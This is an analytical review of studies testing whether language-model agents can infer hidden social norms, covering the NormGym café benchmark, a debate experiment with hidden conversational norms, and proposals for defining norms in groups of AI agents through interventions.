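*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* also gives sanctions a large role. On this theory, people act by continuing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text. They answer the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" A frown changes what they do because it is part of the situation, without first being converted into a number for a calculation. An earlier version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), likewise defines norms through conventional patterns of approval and disapproval.

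The theory separates explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to a stranger. People keep an explicit norm in mind while they act, as a language model uses an instruction in its prompt. Experience gradually builds implicit norms into long-term memory, as training builds regularities into a model's weights.

Theories in which people maximise a reward have to specify in numbers what each person wants, and small changes in those numbers can alter the result. The pattern theory does not need these numbers, and its supporters consider it simpler for that reason. But its model still absorbs people's wants from the human writing it learned from, and relying on that writing is a far larger assumption than a few numbers. The theory also begins with an adult who already has a culture, and explicitly leaves aside how a child acquires one.

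A newcomer who wants to avoid bad consequences has to find out which of her actions caused them. If she instead continues the patterns she sees, she may continue all of them, including habits that nobody enforces, unless she gives other people's reactions much more weight than repetition.

### Fifty hidden norms

*NormGym*, which appeared in November 2026, places a newcomer in a café drawn as a grid, with five to nine other agents. The newcomer has to reach a place such as the counter and then leave. It can break the community's norm as easily as keep it, but any agent that breaks it gets a red cross, visible to everyone, for one step.

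The researchers wrote 50 norms of four kinds:

- Access norms restrict where agents may go. For example, everyone must leave by the left door.
- Procedure norms govern how or when agents move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag.
- Allocation norms divide up doors, seats or space. For example, agents in orange shirts must use one door and agents in green another.

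The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café and writes down its best guess at the norm after each one. The researchers then freeze the last guess and test the newcomer three times in the café and three times in another setting, such as a bank or a library. They arrange each test so that the shortest route breaks the norm. A test counts as a success only if the newcomer completes both parts of its task without a single violation:

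| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in another setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the norm stated | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café, so the tasks themselves were not the problem. Obedience was not the problem either, since stating the norm raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success by 46.7 percentage points. More than four-fifths of its failures therefore came from not having worked out the norm. The best of four smaller models succeeded in only 3.3% of the café tests.

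The human figure is based on the best result for each norm, not the average. Fifty people tried two norms each from a set of 25, or four people per norm. If each person had a 41% chance of success, at least one of four would succeed 88% of the time. The typical participant may therefore have done no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers included people mainly to check that the norms were learnable, and the comparison supports only that conclusion.

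### What the models learned from

The models' guesses improved most after a model's own violation of the norm, less after another agent's violation, and hardly at all after other agents acted without a penalty. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule without getting a cross. Any one of these moves was enough to refute the guess, because every violation of the actual norm drew a cross, but the model kept its guess until it received a cross itself. Most of the human participants, by contrast, said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

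Part of this difference may come from how the models received the evidence. In the published prompts, the record of recent steps listed the newcomer's own penalties in words. Other agents' penalties appeared only as crosses in the current picture, and the record of their movements went back only ten steps. A model could still have revised its guess at each step, so the format alone doesn't explain the 173 moves. But a version that recorded everyone's penalties in the same way would show how much of the weakness comes from the models themselves.

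The models also inferred rules that didn't exist. Of the rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43% had no basis in the norm and another 29% repeated the task's instructions. In one case, it described a bent queue correctly but added a compulsory exit route and several forbidden areas. The scoring gave it little reason to work out which rules were real. The newcomer lost 20 points for a violation and 0.1 for each step, so a ten-step detour lost it one point. By the same calculation as for the child and the chair, it should take that detour whenever it thinks the direct route has more than about a 5% chance of being forbidden. A model could therefore succeed in these tests by avoiding violations, without knowing what was allowed.

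The researchers also further trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Before this training, it never succeeded. The best method, which taught it both to choose permitted actions and to judge whether other agents' moves were violations, raised its success to seven of 51 tests (13.7%). Even then, it hardly revised its guesses in response to what other agents did.

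Training on judgments alone raised the model's accuracy at recognising violations of unfamiliar norms from 53.4%, barely above chance, to 79.9%, but its success as a newcomer stayed at zero. This is some evidence that a model can get better at classifying other agents' conduct without getting better at acting among them. However, the model completed only 23.5% of its goals, so it would often have failed even if it had known the norm perfectly.

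### Forty-eight norms for a debate

In an October 2026 paper, Wynn and colleagues used conversation instead of movement. Hadfield co-wrote both studies. A small model, Gemma-3 4B, joined two others to discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. The other two shared their reasoning only if Gemma's message followed a hidden norm. Otherwise, they wrote "No response." The 48 norms included using a lightning-bolt emoji, opening with "Great question!" and using the made-up word "frim" three times.

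The newcomer first watched the others and then took part more and more often over 50 questions. When it could rely only on a memory of its last ten discussions, it rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy on the questions stayed below 30%. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, made little difference.

The instructions may explain much of this failure. In *NormGym*, the prompt includes an instruction to work out the group's social norm. The debate prompt contains no mention of a norm, only advice to find constructive ways to re-establish dialogue if others won't engage. A newcomer who gets no reply could reasonably conclude that its argument was poor or that the others were busy. The three-year-olds who saw a stranger push a snail shell with a piece of wood didn't need to be told to look for a norm, because they already expected there to be a right way to do things. The newcomer may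 have lacked that expectation rather than the ability to identify a rule.

The researchers then added a "normative module", a second model that rewrote the newcomer's messages to fit the group. They tried four designs. The simplest showed the module some past conversations and asked it to make the message consistent with them. The others first tried to state the norm, and one of those compared accepted messages with rejected ones. The simplest design did best, following the norm about 61% of the time, which is what the pattern theory might lead one to expect. But success depended heavily on the kind of norm:

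| What the norm required | How often modules followed it |
|---|---|
| Inserting a symbol, emoji or fixed phrase | 61% |
| Using a word at least a certain number of times | 42% |
| Replacing a word with a made-up one | 30% |
| Meeting an exact count | 17% |

Some differences had nothing to do with how hard the rule was. With the simplest design, the model Qwen3 8B began messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time when that was the norm instead. A model that had learned the general rule of opening with a particular word should have followed both norms.

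### Copying habits that nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues next gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced, such as using a star or the word "velmish". The better a module followed the norm, the more of these habits it copied. One module wrote that every response must contain the lightning bolt, the star, "velmish" and the word "side", although only the lightning bolt was compulsory. Designs that took the group's refusals into account still copied the habits, but less.

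In a further test, some members had long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet, and the newcomer had to keep its answers under 200 words. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half with the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B. This suggests that the modules did not leave out useless steps, as children do when efficiency matters. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the modules imitate indiscriminately, but the evidence is indirect, because a module could also have dropped the compulsory symbol while shortening a message.

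*NormGym*, by contrast, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never named an unenforced habit as the norm, though such habits could mislead it too. The researchers took eight norms that the model had mastered and gave all the other agents an additional, unenforced habit, such as always using the same door. The model still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, which each banned a particular door. In one of these, the other agents paused after every move, and the model built the pauses into a rule about queueing and giving way.

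The studies differ in so many ways that their results don't really conflict:

| | *NormGym* | Wynn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models that had to find the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | Smaller models, including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 8B |
| Norms in the copying test | Eight that the model had already mastered | Norms that modules often failed to follow |
| Sanction | A cross on the exact step | Silence in reply to a whole message |
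| Who had the habit | Every other agent | Individual agents |
| What counted as an error | Failing the test or naming the habit as the norm | Copying the habit at all |

The last row matters most, because a newcomer in the café could copy a harmless habit on every visit and still get a perfect score, whereas any copying counted against it in the debate. Sanctions were also easier to interpret in the café, where a cross followed one of five possible actions, than in the debate, where silence might be a response to any feature of a message of up to 200 words. But the debate offered evidence that the café did not. If one member never uses a star and the others still talk to it, stars can't be compulsory. The modules often failed to use this evidence, much as GPT-5.6 Sol ignored the 173 moves.

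The instructions again make the results harder to interpret. Wynn and colleagues told the simplest module to match the patterns in past conversations, so copying the star was a correct response. The same instructions can't justify copying by the module that compared accepted and rejected messages, because they asked that module for the minimal rule that explained the difference.

A stronger model might well copy less, but nobody has run GPT-5.6 Sol in the debate or Gemma 4 31B in the café. Neither study tested newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, and nobody seems to have tested them since, so the scores may already be out of date.

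### Norms or hidden rules

A model that fails to learn that everyone must use the left door may be bad at learning norms in particular, or at learning any hidden rule from evidence scattered over time. Only a failure confined to norms would suggest that learning them takes something other than general inference. Neither study can distinguish these two explanations, because neither tests models on a regularity that is equally hidden but unrelated to anyone's approval.

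A control in which the hidden rule isn't a norm would be easy to add to *NormGym*. The researchers could keep the grid, movements, crosses and penalties, but tell the newcomer that it was a robot in a warehouse where certain moves cause a short circuit. The other robots would avoid those moves for the same reason. Only the description would change, while the correct answer and the evidence for it would stay the same. If models scored about the same in both settings, their trouble would be with hidden rules in general. If they did much better in the warehouse, something about norms would be making the task harder. Existing benchmarks of non-social hidden rules, such as ARC-AGI-3, can't replace this control because their tasks differ from *NormGym*'s café in too many other ways.

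The results so far suggest a general difficulty with learning rather than one specific to norms. Keeping a guess that 173 observations contradict is a failure to use counterexamples, which also matter in physics. Counting words exactly is hard whether or not anyone disapproves of a wrong count. The researchers also trained an ordinary reinforcement learner from scratch on each norm in *NormGym* for a million steps, deducting 20 points for each violation. It succeeded in only 8.0% or 12.7% of café tests, depending on its design, and spent more than half its time waiting, apparently to avoid penalties. When the researchers removed the penalties for violations and collisions, it completed nearly every task and ignored the norms. These rules are evidently hard to find even for a learner with no notion of approval, but the comparison is only suggestive because such a program learns very differently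 from a language model.

The café may also be only weakly social, since the other agents follow a script and the crosses appear automatically. No agent decides to disapprove of anything, and the newcomer never has a chance to object to someone else's conduct. The debate is a little closer to what Hadfield and colleagues mean by enforcement, because the members themselves withhold their help. In both studies, though, the newcomer only has to comply and doesn't have to correct anyone else, as a three-year-old does when correcting a puppet.

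### Removing the sanctions

A group of models can behave alike without having a norm, just as animals in a dry landscape may all drink at the only waterhole. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, propose to tell the difference by intervening. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Check that behaviour in the group has become more uniform.
2. Take away the agents' means of rewarding or punishing one another, and see whether the uniformity disappears.
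3. Run the group again from similar starting conditions, and see whether it can settle on something else.

The third step is meant to exclude outcomes that competition forces on everyone. For example, rival trading firms push each other towards the fastest possible connection, and no market settles on a slower one. By contrast, some countries have settled on driving on the left and others on the right.

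Anagnou and Salge apply their definition to two published experiments. In one, a language model gave up a correct answer after reading that several other participants had all chosen a wrong one. By their definition this was not a norm of the group, because the other participants were lines of text that could not respond or be affected. In the other, 24 agents met in pairs and chose names for an object, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The shared name did count as a norm, because each agent's choice affected the other's score and different runs ended with different names. A follow-up study found that above a certain group size, which depended on the model and the words, every run that reached agreement settled on the same name. By their definition the name was not a norm in those groups, although agents still rewarded each other for using it.

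The second step needs care with norms that people follow for their own sake, since these survive when enforcement stops. Anagnou and Salge still count them as norms if the group enforced them earlier, so applying the test requires knowing the group's history. Under the third step, a rule against killing members of one's own society would not count as a norm if every society would arrive at some version of it, so their definition suits conventions better than morality.

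It also has an odd implication for the café. If the researchers removed the crosses, the scripted agents would still obey, because their script doesn't allow violations, so the group isn't what keeps their behaviour regular. This is another reason to describe the task as finding a hidden rule. It doesn't invalidate *NormGym* as a test of learning, since a newcomer to a real community can't usually change its rules either.

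Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026, *Behavior is Not Enough*) intervened on a group's discussions and choice of partners, and asked the agents what they expected. Twelve agents, in groups of four, decided how much of ten units to put into a shared fund over 20 rounds. As in the human experiment that Sripada and Stich describe, each unit returned 0.4 units to every member. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was socially acceptable, which separates the descriptive norm from something close to the injunctive one.

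Agents came to agree about what was typical and what was acceptable, but they agreed more closely about what was typical. In every model except GPT-4o-mini, agents that gave less than they had called acceptable tended to give more in the next round. Just asking agents the questions raised contributions in all four models, by 0.58 to 1.39 units.

That last result limits what the others can show. The researchers put each agent's answers into its next prompt and told it that it might adjust to what the group seemed to expect. An agent that gives 8 after reading that it called 8 acceptable may be following a norm or just staying near a number in its prompt. The models were also small and old by the standards of late 2026. A better experiment would sometimes put a false number into the prompt, attributed to another group, to see whether the agents moved towards that as well.

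Interventions of this kind would also test more clearly whether a newcomer has learned what a group enforces. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that AI systems should be able to adapt when a society's norms change, but the norms in both studies of newcomers stay fixed. Suppose everyone in the café uses the left door and moves only on even turns, except one careless agent who does neither. At first, agents get a cross only for using the wrong door. Halfway through, they stop getting crosses for doors and start getting them for moving on odd turns. The other agents behave exactly as before. A newcomer that tracks enforcement should start using the nearest door and avoid moving on odd turns, while one that has only absorbed the group's habits would have no reason to change.
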